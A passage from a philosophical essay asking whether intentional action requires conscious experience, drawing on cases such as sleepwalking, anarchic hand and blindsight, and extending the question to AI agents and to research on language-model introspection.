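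Bianchi leaves action during sleep as a question for research. Amacker and colleagues' recordings are relevant because they compare sleepwalking with ordinary stirrings, some of which involved scratching. Arousal seemed to reach the front of the brain in those stirrings but not in sleepwalking, so the executive system may be more involved in scratching than in sleepwalking. If so, on Bianchi's account, scratching an itch could better qualify as an action than sleepwalking, even when the sleepwalking is much more elaborate. But the recordings do not show whether the executive system directs the scratching.

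## What the cases show about whether action needs experience

Nobody can yet tell whether a sleeper who scratches an itch feels it. Many of the other cases are similarly uncertain. The table gives the most plausible answers to the five questions about each case, along with what the person was unaware of.

| Case | Unaware of | Goal? | Adjusts? | Fits wider aims? | Knows what they are doing? | Could stop? |
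|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleepwalking | The real situation, and sometimes perhaps everything | Often | Often | Disputed | Disputed | Probably not |
| Parks's drive | Unknown | Probably | Probably | Only the destination | Unknown | Unknown |
| Parks's attack | Unknown, but at least whom he was attacking | Unclear | Perhaps | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anarchic hand | Any sense of making the movement | Yes, but not the patient's | Yes | Usually not | Only by watching | Only by force |
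| Utilization behaviour | Nothing obvious | Yes | Yes | Often not | Yes | Doubtful |
| G.Y.'s guesses | The flash (disputed) | Yes | His answers track the flash | Yes | Yes, that he is guessing | Yes |
| T.N.'s detours | The obstacles, and avoiding them | Apparently | Yes | Yes | No | He could stop walking |
| D.F. posting a card | The slot's angle (disputed) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Habitual gear change | Perhaps nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
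| Driving to the office by mistake | Where she is going | Only the routine's | Yes | No | Only that she is driving | Yes, once she notices |
| Idle tongue movement | The movement (disputed) | None apparent | Perhaps | Neither way | Disputed | Yes, once she notices |

G.Y.'s guesses, D.F.'s posting and the driver's gear change are the clearest intentional actions among these cases. All three people are pursuing something they want, could refrain, and know what they are doing under some description. They are awake and have other experiences, even if they don't experience the flash, the angle of the slot or the gear lever.

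When people do not know what they are doing, they may still move skilfully, but usually not intentionally. T.N. does not step round the tripod on purpose, and the driver does not go to her office on purpose. These conclusions follow from Davidson's account as well as Anscombe's, so they don't depend only on Anscombe's requirement that agents know what they are doing. T.N. believes the corridor is empty, so he has no reason to step round anything.

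However, people who know what they are doing cannot always control it. The man with utilization behaviour who ate the apple knew what he was doing, but he may have been unable to stop himself.

None of these people clearly acted intentionally while clearly experiencing nothing. Sleepwalkers who report no experience come closest, but most conclusions about them are doubtful. The less a sleepwalker seems to have experienced, the harder it is to establish that he had a reason for what he did.

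### Bayne's argument

If Bayne is right that willing must be conscious, we should not expect to find a clear example. By a volition, or act of will, he means a mental state that starts a movement and guides it. Someone can have an intention for weeks, even while asleep, but a volition exists only while it is affecting what she does or thinks. By "conscious" he means experienced, not just accessible. He argues in three steps:

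1. Willing belongs to the whole agent, at the personal level.
2. Whatever belongs to the whole agent must be able to contribute to her central coordinating agency.
3. Only conscious representations can contribute to central coordinating agency.

It follows that nobody can will anything unconsciously.

Bayne thinks it is self-evident that willing belongs to the whole agent. He needs to say so because, in cases of anarchic hand, something in the patient starts and guides the hand although she does not will its movements.

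Central coordinating agency is, roughly, whatever lets a person bring together what she perceives, believes and wants, and so direct her behaviour as a whole. Phillips and Block's *Debate on Unconscious Perception* (2016) attributes the idea to the philosopher Tyler Burge. Bayne takes it from Phillips, in *Unconscious Perception Reconsidered*. According to Zięba, Phillips says little about how central coordinating agency works, and mostly gives examples of what falls outside it. If a picture that someone cannot consciously see widens her pupils or speeds up her response, this does not show that she can use the picture to guide what she does.

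The controversial claim is that only conscious representations can contribute. Bayne uses "conscious" to mean experienced, so he cannot make the claim true by definition without assuming what he wants to prove. He argues for it from perception. Unconscious information can speed up or slow down a person's thinking, but he holds that she must be conscious of it before she can weigh it against her beliefs and desires. Zięba gives an example that the philosopher Assaf Weksler suggested. If a tomato appears too briefly for someone to see it consciously, she may be quicker to notice tomatoes afterwards, but she will not decide to pick it up, even if she wants one.

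Bayne adds, borrowing a phrase from Block, that experience seems to "grease the wheels" of access, and he extends the point from perception to willing. But access may still be possible without experience, even if experience makes it easier. And what holds for perceiving, which takes in information, may not hold for willing, which puts a decision into effect.

### Pacing the room and playing from habit

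One objection is that people do many things without seeming to experience doing them, such as pacing while lost in thought, doodling or drumming their fingers on a desk. Bayne suggests that someone pacing a room has a background experience of pacing, to which she pays no attention. He denies that a person with an anarchic hand is really the one making its movements, but he accepts that the pacing is the person's own action. She would stop if she noticed a venomous snake in the corner, so her pacing is sensitive to what she knows and wants.

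Zięba thinks that people often do such things without consciously intending to. He considers several strands of agentive experience that other philosophers have distinguished. Someone tapping her foot may feel it move and experience the movement as hers, but have no sense of achieving a goal. He concludes that an action does not need every strand, and that no single strand seems essential.

Bayne and Zięba could both be right that the person has some experience of her foot. But Bayne needs to show that she experiences willing it to move, which is different from experiencing its movement. He offers no independent evidence that people have this experience of willing whenever they fidget.

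Experts also pose a problem because they sometimes seem to perform best when they are least aware of their movements. Bayne answers that they still know what they are doing, without having to attend to it. He thinks that with practice, a person who may once have willed each movement separately comes to will a whole sequence and leaves the details to subpersonal mechanisms. Like Dennett, he suggests that Armstrong's lorry driver may have experienced the road and forgotten it.

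Bayne's answer fits the typists who slow down after mistakes they deny making. They intend to type the word, and a subpersonal process controls the keystrokes. But if we call all unconscious guidance subpersonal just because it is unconscious, no discovery could count against his view. We need some other way to tell which guidance belongs to the person.

### Whether unconscious information can reach the whole agent

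Shepherd and Mylopoulos offer such a test. They ask whether a person can use a piece of information to control what she does. D.F. seems to pass this test when she posts the card through the slot. If she does not experience the slot's angle, Bayne's claim about perception is false by this test.

Shepherd and Mylopoulos also discuss a 2013 experiment by Charles and colleagues, in which people judged whether a number was larger or smaller than 5. The number appeared for 16 to 100 milliseconds before something else covered it. Even when participants said they had not seen the number, they could tell better than chance whether their answer was right. Shepherd and Mylopoulos suggest that people may have indirect access to such unconscious information through a sense of how well they are doing.

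Bayne could accept this result, because he claims only that unconscious representations cannot contribute directly. If the participants had a conscious feeling of doubt, that feeling could have informed their judgement while the number remained unconscious. Shepherd and Mylopoulos reply that one would need a special reason to insist on direct access. Bayne has some reason, since he wants to know which states the person herself can reason with, and she cannot work out what the number was from a vague sense of having gone wrong.

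The verdict therefore depends on how widely a person must be able to use a piece of information before it counts as hers. Shepherd and Mylopoulos note that the standard Bayne proposed in 2013 is demanding enough to exclude even the information guiding blindsight patients. D.F.'s information about the slot's angle would probably fail such a standard too, because her use of it is so limited. Block complains that every proposal for distinguishing the personal from the subpersonal has "an air of postulation". Shepherd and Mylopoulos allow that other tests may be useful.

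None of these experiments directly tests unconscious willing. D.F. may not experience the angle, but nobody suggests that she posts the card without any experience of trying to. Her case bears on Bayne's claim about willing only through the analogy with perception that he uses to support it.

A weaker version of Bayne's claim fits the cases at least as well. On this version, a representation must be access-conscious before it can contribute to central coordinating agency, but the person need not experience it. This would explain why Pete did not go back for his son and why T.N. had no intention of avoiding the tripod. It is also close to Levy's explanation of why sleepwalkers cannot weigh what they are doing against their values. To show that experience is necessary as well, Bayne would need a case in which a person had full access to a fact but could not act on it because they did not experience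 it.

### Mele and Rosenthal on unconscious volitions

The philosophers Alfred Mele and David Rosenthal think volitions can be unconscious. In *Free Will and Scientific Epiphenomenalism* (2018), Mele distinguishes proximal intentions (to do something now) from distal intentions (to do something later). Bayne treats proximal intentions as roughly the same as volitions.

Mele also points out that people can acquire an intention without making a decision. When he reached his office one morning, he unlocked the door. He intended to unlock it, but he had not decided to, because he was not uncertain about what to do. The example shows that not every intentional action has a conscious decision behind it. Mele may still have experienced unlocking the door, so the example is compatible with Bayne's view.

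Experiments by the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet in the 1980s are supposed to provide evidence for unconscious volitions. Libet asked people to flex a wrist whenever they wished and to note when they first became aware of the urge or decision to move. Electrical activity in the brain began to build up on average about 550 milliseconds before the muscles moved (Mele 2013). Participants reported becoming aware of wanting to move only about 200 milliseconds before the movement. Libet concluded that their brains had decided to move about a third of a second before they knew it.

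According to Bayne, Rosenthal takes this build-up, known as the readiness potential, to be a volition that starts unconscious and then becomes conscious. In a 2009 book, Mele likewise argued that Libet's results threaten free will less if proximal intentions need not be conscious.

Bayne replies that the readiness potential may be an urge, which a person may or may not act on, rather than a volition. Mele himself has suggested this. Researchers detect the potential by lining up many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging the activity that came before it, so they don't know how often similar activity occurs without a movement.

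Aaron Schurger and colleagues have a more radical explanation. They suggest that brain activity drifts up and down at random, and that people move when it crosses a threshold. Averaged recordings lined up at those moments would then show a gradual rise, although the brain had decided nothing when the rise began. If either explanation is right, Libet's experiments are poor evidence for unconscious volition, but they don't show that volitions must be conscious either.

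Rosenthal also has an argument that does not depend on Libet. On his theory, a mental state is conscious because the person is aware of being in it, roughly by having a thought about it. The person could have been in the same state without that thought, so any state, including a volition, could occur unconsciously. Bayne objects that this misunderstands what it means to be conscious of one's own states. He cites the philosopher Ernest Sosa's comparison with smiling. We can say that someone smiles a smile, but the smile is not a separate thing that the smiling is directed at. Similarly, being conscious of a pain may simply be having it. The cases of unaware action can't settle this dispute, because it is about what consciousness is.

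Some philosophers also ask why volitions must be conscious if beliefs and desires can be unconscious. Bayne answers that a belief can persist when nothing is going on in a person's mind, while a volition is an event, like a pain or a judgement. He suggests we should be as sceptical about unconscious volition as about unconscious pain. This makes his view more consistent, but it will not persuade anyone who already accepts unconscious perception.

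Lumer (2019), in *Unconscious Motives and Actions*, takes a middle position. He allows that an unconscious intention could cause behaviour in just the way the causal theory requires. He thinks it debatable whether the result would be an action, but holds that it would not be one in the full sense, because the value of acting lies in giving people's conscious selves power over what they do. This explains why we might care whether an intention is conscious, even if an unconscious one could cause the same behaviour.

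### What experience contributes to control

Experience could help people act even if action does not require it. Shepherd argues in *Conscious Action/Zombie Action* that it does help, and begins with the experience of trying. Someone lifting a heavy weight feels strain in her muscles and also experiences directing her effort towards lifting it. The psychologist Daniel Wegner held that this sort of experience is misleading. On his account, people think of an action, see their body perform it and infer that their conscious will caused it, when unconscious mechanisms produced both the thought and the movement.

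Shepherd argues, on the contrary, that the brain activity underlying the experience of trying is part of the activity by which people try. If so, the experience does not merely register an effort that other brain activity produces. But he does not claim that all trying is conscious. He says that on a long walk, when his mind is on other things, he has no experience of trying to move his legs.

Shepherd also challenges Clark's claim that conscious vision helps people to choose actions but not to control their movements. In a 2008 study, Gonzalez and colleagues had people pick up objects against a background that made the objects look larger or smaller than they were. The illusion affected people when they used their thumb and ring finger, but not when they used their thumb and index finger, as they normally would. Conscious vision may therefore matter more when a movement is awkward or new.

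In another study, by Caljouw and colleagues, people hit a ball towards the point of an arrow whose tails made the point look nearer or further away than it was. When the experimenters flipped the tails after the swing had begun, participants changed how hard they hit the ball to suit the point's new apparent position. The illusion was apparently still affecting the movement while it was under way.

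Both effects probably depend on the ventral stream, and not everything in the ventral stream is conscious. Shepherd replies that the main reason for denying conscious vision a role was the belief that the ventral stream does not help control movements. These studies undermine that belief. He thinks it would be arbitrary to say that unconscious information guided the participants when that information matched the illusion they consciously saw.

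That is a reasonable conclusion about healthy people, but it means only that conscious vision sometimes contributes to control, not that control requires it. Shepherd, like his opponents, also assumes that experiences have some effect on behaviour. The participants both experienced the arrow and had information about it, so the studies cannot separate the effects of the two.

### Behaviour as evidence of consciousness

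When a patient with severe brain damage cannot say whether she is conscious, doctors may try to infer it from her behaviour. If only conscious people act intentionally, purposeful behaviour would be good evidence that she is.

In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned a woman whom doctors had classed as vegetative, meaning that she was awake at times but showed no sign of awareness. They asked her to imagine playing tennis and then visiting the rooms of her house. Her brain activity was indistinguishable from that of healthy people doing the same, so she had apparently followed the instructions without moving.

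In *The Neuroethics of Agency*, Azevedo and Andrade (2021) describe the dispute over such results. Will Davies and Neil Levy argue that following a command is strong evidence of intentional agency, and that intentional agency is strong evidence of consciousness. Colin Klein replies that responding to a command does not by itself make someone an intentional agent. Azevedo and Andrade agree with Klein that the response might be automatic, and they accuse Davies and Levy of assuming what they need to prove.

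The accusation seems too harsh, since Davies and Levy claim only that the response is evidence of consciousness. A patient who imagines playing tennis on request has to understand the words and do something that no reflex obviously explains. But their inference assumes that agency and consciousness normally go together, so we can't use patients like Owen's to show that action needs experience. We would already be relying on that connection to decide that they were conscious.

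Bayne has defended purposeful behaviour as a general sign of consciousness. He points out that reporting an experience is itself an action. His view requires only a strong correlation between purposeful behaviour and consciousness, so it allows exceptions. Azevedo and Andrade disagree, arguing that agency is an unreliable sign. People with locked-in syndrome, for example, are fully conscious but almost completely paralysed, and doctors may mistake them for coma patients.

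Locked-in syndrome shows that a person can be conscious without visible behaviour, but it does not show that purposeful behaviour is poor evidence of consciousness when it does occur. Azevedo and Andrade also cite blindsight, in which a patient may walk round an obstacle he cannot consciously see. His behaviour misleads us about what he experiences, but we would still be right to infer from it that he is conscious.

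Sleepwalkers would be a more serious problem for Bayne if some of them cook or drive while experiencing nothing, because even elaborate behaviour could then occur without experience. He could treat them as exceptions, but doctors would then have to ask whether a patient with brain damage might also be an exception.

### Limits on any inference from the cases

All of these people are conscious beings whose experience is only partly or temporarily absent. Even if Parks experienced nothing on his drive, he had learned to drive, come to know the route and grown fond of his parents-in-law while awake. His behaviour that night may have depended on those years of conscious experience. A case like his could show that a person can act during a gap in experience, but not that a being that had never experienced anything could act, or even have the desires and beliefs that give people their reasons.

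The evidence that experience was absent is also weak, because it consists mostly of people saying they experienced nothing, or saying nothing at all. They may have forgotten, been too cautious to report a faint impression, or lacked the words for a strange one. Phillips (2021), in *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis*, argues that we should assume perception is conscious unless we have good reason to think otherwise. That assumption makes sense for a patient whose answers change with the wording of the question, although a reason to doubt her report does not show that she had an experience. If we applied the assumption to every denial, the claim that action needs experience could never be shown to be false.

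Lastly, people who lose experience usually lose access as well. A sleepwalker who experiences nothing also seems unable to reason about where he is or to tell anyone what he is doing. If he does not act intentionally, either loss could be the reason. Blindsight comes closer to separating the two losses. The information that guides G.Y.'s guesses may be missing from his experience, but his trouble with picking the empty location suggests that it is also hard for him to use.

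To separate access from experience, we would need a patient like the one Block imagined, who could use information from his blind region as freely as anyone else uses what they see, but without visual experience of it. Nobody has yet found such a patient. If he were thirsty and reached for a glass in that region without prompting, he would be acting for a reason on that information. He would still have other experiences, including his thirst.

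## Using the cases as analogies for AI systems

Even the patient Block imagined would feel thirsty. Some philosophers think that an artificial intelligence (AI) system could act while experiencing nothing at all, and several of them mention things that people do without noticing. Their argument has three steps:

1. People sometimes act intentionally without experiencing what they are doing or what guides them.
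2. So experience is not required for each action.
3. So a system with goals, representations of its surroundings and flexible control could act with no experience at all.

The cases give some support to the claim that people can act intentionally without awareness. D.F. posts her card intentionally and may not experience the slot's angle, though philosophers dispute this. But the conclusion about AI systems concerns a whole agent, and a single act like this doesn't show that an agent could act intentionally with no experience at all. D.F. has many other experiences while she posts the card, and she learned to use her hands during a conscious life.

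Longin (2020) made an early version of the comparison in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*. He suggests that people may not always act as Davidson's theory describes, because most of what they do each day is automatic and subconscious. He concludes that agency comes in degrees, and that machines could have some of it without humanlike beliefs and desires. Habits are doubtful support for agency without such beliefs and desires, since a driver who changes gear automatically still wants to get home.

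Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, explains why we shouldn't start with single acts. The "problem of action" is whether a piece of behaviour is something an agent does or something that merely happens to it. The "problem of agenthood" is whether the system can act at all. Philosophers have mostly ignored the second problem because they write about healthy adults, whom everyone accepts as agents. The case of Kenneth Parks also raises only the first problem, since everyone agrees that he could act and the doubt is about whether he was acting that night. We can't assume that an AI system is able to act, so a resemblance between its output and an absent-minded gear change tells us little about whether the output is an action.

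### Belief, desire and intention without experience

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, imagines philosophers helping to build a robot that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. They can give it any ability except experience. She argues that they could succeed in principle, but accepts that the robot would need access consciousness. Her first piece of evidence is that people often drive without being aware of every press of the brake or turn of the wheel.

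Semler distinguishes the capacity for moral agency from its exercise. If the exercise requires experience, experience must play a part in the actions themselves, whereas if the capacity requires it, only beings that can have experiences are agents. Semler's conclusion is about the capacity, but her example of a driver is relevant only to the exercise, because the driver is a conscious being even if she hardly notices the brake.

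Semler agrees that the argument needs more than this, and turns to the mental states that, on the standard theory, cause intentional action. A woman may take her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, without any experience of holding that belief. A teacher may want a marker for the whiteboard without any feeling of wanting it. Someone who raises her arm may feel that it is heavy, but Semler holds that there is nothing it is like to intend to raise it.

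Bayne would reject the example of the arm, because he thinks people experience willing their movements. The other two examples have the same weakness as the example of the driver, because both women are conscious. Perhaps the traveller has the belief about Switzerland partly because it could come to mind.

Semler has better support in the leading theories of belief. Depending on the theory, believing something means having an internal representation of it, behaving in ways that the belief would explain, or being in a state with the right causes and effects. None of these definitions includes experience. A popular account of desire likewise defines it by how it combines with belief to produce action. Theories that define desire by pleasure require feelings, but Semler objects that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure can't be the desire.

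This argument doesn't depend on cases of unaware action. If one of these theories is right, a system could have beliefs and desires without experience, even if no human has ever acted without experience. If they are all wrong, the case of the inattentive driver doesn't help show that such a system is possible.

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, also separates agency from experience. On his account, a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternatives to choose from, and controls its actions through states such as beliefs and desires. A philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves like a person but experiences nothing, could meet all three conditions. List acknowledges that some philosophers think agency requires consciousness, but he prefers definitions with as few assumptions as possible. This is a sensible way to separate the question of agency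 from that of consciousness, but it isn't evidence that agency can exist without experience.

Corporations may be a better analogy than drivers, because they might be whole agents. List argues that well-organised groups can meet his conditions for agency, and few people think a company feels anything. But Semler points out that a company contains conscious people. Someone who thinks agency requires experience can say the company's agency comes from those people.

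### How to tell whether an artificial system acts

List proposes asking whether treating a system as an agent explains its behaviour clearly better than any alternative. A mechanical explanation of a thermostat is simpler than saying that it "believes" the room is cold and "wants" it warmer, and works just as well. The same is true of a chess computer. We can rarely explain what people do without referring to their beliefs and desires. List thinks this may also be true of AI systems that are too complex for us to explain in any other way.

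Wong calls this kind of test behavioural, and thinks it is too easy to pass. People attribute agency even to geometric shapes moving on a screen. The human cases suggest a similar worry, since an anarchic hand reaches for objects and adjusts its grip, but the patient is not the one acting. An architectural test checks whether a system has the kind of internal organisation that underlies agency in people or animals, but it may exclude agents built in an unfamiliar way. Wong therefore recommends using both tests.

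When Wong applied both tests to the 2024 versions of ChatGPT, the results were mixed. Their conversation was hard to tell from a person's, and their training by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system to earn more reward, seemed to give them goals "in some sense". But they did poorly on puzzles that required abstract reasoning.

*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025; working paper updated July 2026) describes more recent systems that write software, operate computers and use websites. Most modern agents have components for reasoning, planning, memory, tool use and continual adaptation. If a user asks for a cinema ticket, an agent might look up showings and reviews, consider what the user usually likes, and buy the ticket without instructions for each step. People still set most of the final goals.

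Chai and Railton divide agency into seven capacities. An agent can represent its surroundings, its own state and its options. It has goals, estimates the value of each option, and chooses one. It can also plan and monitor what it does, learn when results differ from its expectations, and do all this without outside control. Each capacity comes in degrees. A sponge larva can swim towards light and find a place to settle on a reef, but it cannot plan.

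The list doesn't mention experience. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, similarly holds that abilities such as monitoring one's own thinking could in principle exist without consciousness. Chai and Railton see little reason to think present AI agents have experiences, and they leave open whether an agent would need experiences to solve problems as generally as people do. They think a system's model of itself might be the beginning of access consciousness, but they define that as the ability to represent one's own mental states, which is more demanding than Block's definition.

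### Véliz's moral zombies

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks us to imagine beings that behave exactly as we do in moral matters but feel nothing. They give to charity and protect the vulnerable, but they also insult and betray people. Véliz thinks we can conceive of such beings, but not as moral agents. She also thinks algorithms resemble them.

Suppose a robot sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. In Véliz's view, the person's difficulty is an instruction for the robot and not a reason, because a reason is something the agent cares about. The robot cannot want to relieve the person's aching arms, since it has no desires and no idea how an ache feels. Its "values" are at most a list of items with numerical weights.

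Véliz's argument seriously challenges the analogy with driving. A driver who changes gear without noticing still cares about getting home. If Véliz is right, the driver could act for a reason without experiencing the gear lever, but could not care where she was going if she had no experience at all.

Semler replies that people often feel the pull of moral reasons, but that the feeling isn't necessary. If we learned that someone had made a series of sensitive moral decisions without any feelings influencing her, we would not conclude that she was unresponsive to reasons. People can also understand harms they have never suffered. We can see why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, even though we cannot imagine what its suffering is like.

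Véliz can accept the octopus example because she requires only some sense of what pleasure and pain are, which everyone in Semler's examples has. Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without any consciousness, so her claim that such a being is possible is partly speculative. Véliz's argument seems stronger for moral action, which may require some grasp of what it is like to be hurt, than for actions like buying a ticket.

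Véliz also writes that people can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. This no longer clearly distinguishes algorithms from people, because users can now change what an AI agent does by explaining in ordinary language why it should do something else. Véliz could still reply that the explanation is only another instruction.

### Doubts about current systems

Other philosophers deny that current AI systems are agents, but their reasons have little to do with experience. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) say that a bacterium swimming towards nutrients has basic agency without being conscious. They argue that AI systems lack even this, because they pursue objectives that people have set and cannot adapt to new circumstances. The claim about adaptation is out of date,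 since Chai and Railton describe methods that let agents adjust during a task. The argument about objectives is weaker than it seems, because a bacterium didn't choose its goals either.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) points out that AI systems are not known to have the kind of mental states philosophers use to explain action, and suggests that they therefore lack genuine agency. But not knowing whether they have such states is a reason to suspend judgement about whether they act, not to deny it. In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), Semler goes further and argues that existing systems have no mental states and so cannot act intentionally, though she thinks an AI system could in principle.

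List is more open to the idea that language models have beliefs. He cites an argument by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that a system trained only to predict text might develop belief-like states, because an accurate picture of the world helps it predict. Whether a particular system has done so is largely an empirical question that analogies with sleepwalkers or patients cannot settle.

### Whether training could give behaviour a purpose

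Semler, List and Longin mention unaware action only briefly, so a closer comparison has to extend other philosophers' arguments about people. Owens, for example, traces the purpose of Chris's habit of wearing trunks to an earlier, presumably conscious choice. A system that has never experienced anything has made no conscious choices, so its purposes would have to come from somewhere else.

Training is the obvious candidate for the source of an AI system's goals and values. Wong suggests that reinforcement learning may give a system goals, and Chai and Railton compare training to a child's upbringing. Formosa and colleagues compare AI systems to people raised under severe oppression, on the grounds that others have imposed the system's values on it and it cannot examine or revise them.

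Training an AI system by reward is more like training the rats in Adams's experiments than like learning to drive. Those experiments suggest that reward can produce either behaviour that depends on a goal or behaviour that merely follows a cue. We therefore can't tell which kind of behaviour a system has learned just from knowing that developers trained it by reward.

Experimenters could try a version of the devaluation test on AI agents by training an agent to carry out a task in a fixed way, then telling it that the result has become harmful. An agent that carried on would resemble the overtrained rats. If it stopped because it connected the task with the harm, that would be evidence that a goal had been guiding it.

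Passing the test would not show whether the goal was the system's own or its developers'. Wong mentions John Searle's view that whatever meaning a machine's states have comes from the people who build and use it. A trained system's purposes might likewise come from its developers' conscious choices. Chris's habit gets its purpose from his own choice, so the comparison with habit would fail where Owens's argument most depends on it.

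### Anarchic hands and AI agents

An anarchic hand responds mainly to what is in front of it, whereas AI agents can act on information from much earlier. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of people who set up AI companions, describes a woman who had briefly mentioned her regret about a school she never attended. After a scheduled wake-up, her companion searched the school's website, although she had not asked it to. She thought the schedule gave the companion an opportunity to act, but that the companion itself had chosen what to do.

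Her impression is weak evidence that it had. Another participant said her companion seemed more like a being with a soul, although she knew it was not conscious. But the search apparently depended on something the woman had said in another context, which the sight of an object can't explain.

Bayne doubts that a patient could use what she knows, such as that a doughnut is poisoned, to hold back an anarchic hand. AI agents seem better able to use such knowledge, because they can take new information into account when they plan. For example, an agent about to open a file could change its plan if a user said the file contained a virus.

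However, we know that the movements of Mrs GP's anarchic hand are not her actions partly because they conflict with what she wants. An AI system may have nothing that corresponds to Mrs GP. Chai and Railton say that chatbots lack a unified self. If an agent must have a unified self, an AI system's behaviour could be far better organised than an anarchic hand's and still not be anybody's action. They don't draw that conclusion, because they think companies can pursue goals and follow rules without a unified mind.

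Patients with utilization behaviour may be inert until something around them prompts them to act, so they are perhaps a closer match for AI systems that act only when someone prompts them. List considers the objection that such systems take no initiative, and replies that they may be agents only while they are working, like an animal whose agency is dormant while it hibernates. The case of the patient who hung up Lhermitte's painting gives List some support, since the patient probably acted intentionally even though Lhermitte had prompted him.

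### Sleepwalking and hypnosis

People who sleepwalk without experiencing anything may be a poor human model for an AI agent with no experience. List uses sleepwalkers as an example of people who fail his conditions for free will. Those conditions don't require experience, so he must think that sleepwalkers lack agency, alternatives or control. Some sleepwalkers do seem to act for reasons, such as the mothers who search the bed for a lost baby, but they are also the ones who report experiences.

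In *Automatic Minds*, Riva, Wiederhold and Mantovani (2025) compare language models with people under hypnosis. They argue that both show "functional agency", meaning complex, goal-directed behaviour that suits its context. They also argue that both lack "subjective agency", meaning conscious awareness of one's intentions and of owning one's actions.

A hypnotised person can usually hear the hypnotist and feel their own arm rise. At most they have lost agentive experience, the feeling of being the one who is acting, as patients with an anarchic hand have. Hypnosis may show that people can behave purposefully without that feeling, but it doesn't show that something with no experience at all could do the same.

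### Blindsight and what language models report

Blindsight patients deny seeing things that guide their choices. Language models can describe thoughts and feelings fluently, but these descriptions may have little to do with what happens inside them. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about such descriptions, which is that developers train language models to reproduce the way people talk, whereas an animal in pain did not learn to show it by imitating others.

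Some models can give the right answer without acting on it. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) tested models in scenarios where the right action depended on what they or others knew. The weakest models often failed, but when asked only who knew what, they answered correctly 74% of the time about themselves and 86% about a teammate. This resembles the case of the patient R.V., who could tell shapes apart but could not grasp them properly, and is roughly the reverse of blindsight.

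Researchers disagree about whether models can report on their own internal states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that models in some earlier experiments could have worked out the answers from the text they received, without access to their own states. When the researchers removed those clues, the models did little better than chance. In experiments that altered a model's internal states directly, the model may have detected only that something was unusual.

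*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) addressed part of this problem by altering a model's internal states while keeping the text the same. It identified components that affected whether the model reported an alteration and where it located the alteration. The reports therefore depended on internal states and not only on the text. It is less clear whether the model represented those states as its own.

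*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained models to make choices for fictional characters with hidden preferences. With enough training on the choices alone, models could describe the preferences they had learned. Models that described them accurately used more similar internal processes for making a choice and describing the preference. This may help researchers tell accurate self-reports from invented ones, though so far only in a restricted setting. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites other research in which models gave stable descriptions of their personalities that did not match their behaviour.

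All these experiments concern access to internal states, and a model could report its states perfectly without experiencing anything. Its denials of experience are no easier to interpret. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), a study of trained denial in 115 models, argues that models have some access to their own states and asks whether training distorts what they say about them. A model that had learned to deny having experiences would be like a patient whose response criterion is so cautious that they say "no" whatever happens.

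Researchers can at least compare G.Y.'s reports about his blind region with his reports about his sighted side, where everyone agrees that he has visual experiences. They cannot make a similar comparison for language models, because nobody has established that any of the models' reports of experience are true.
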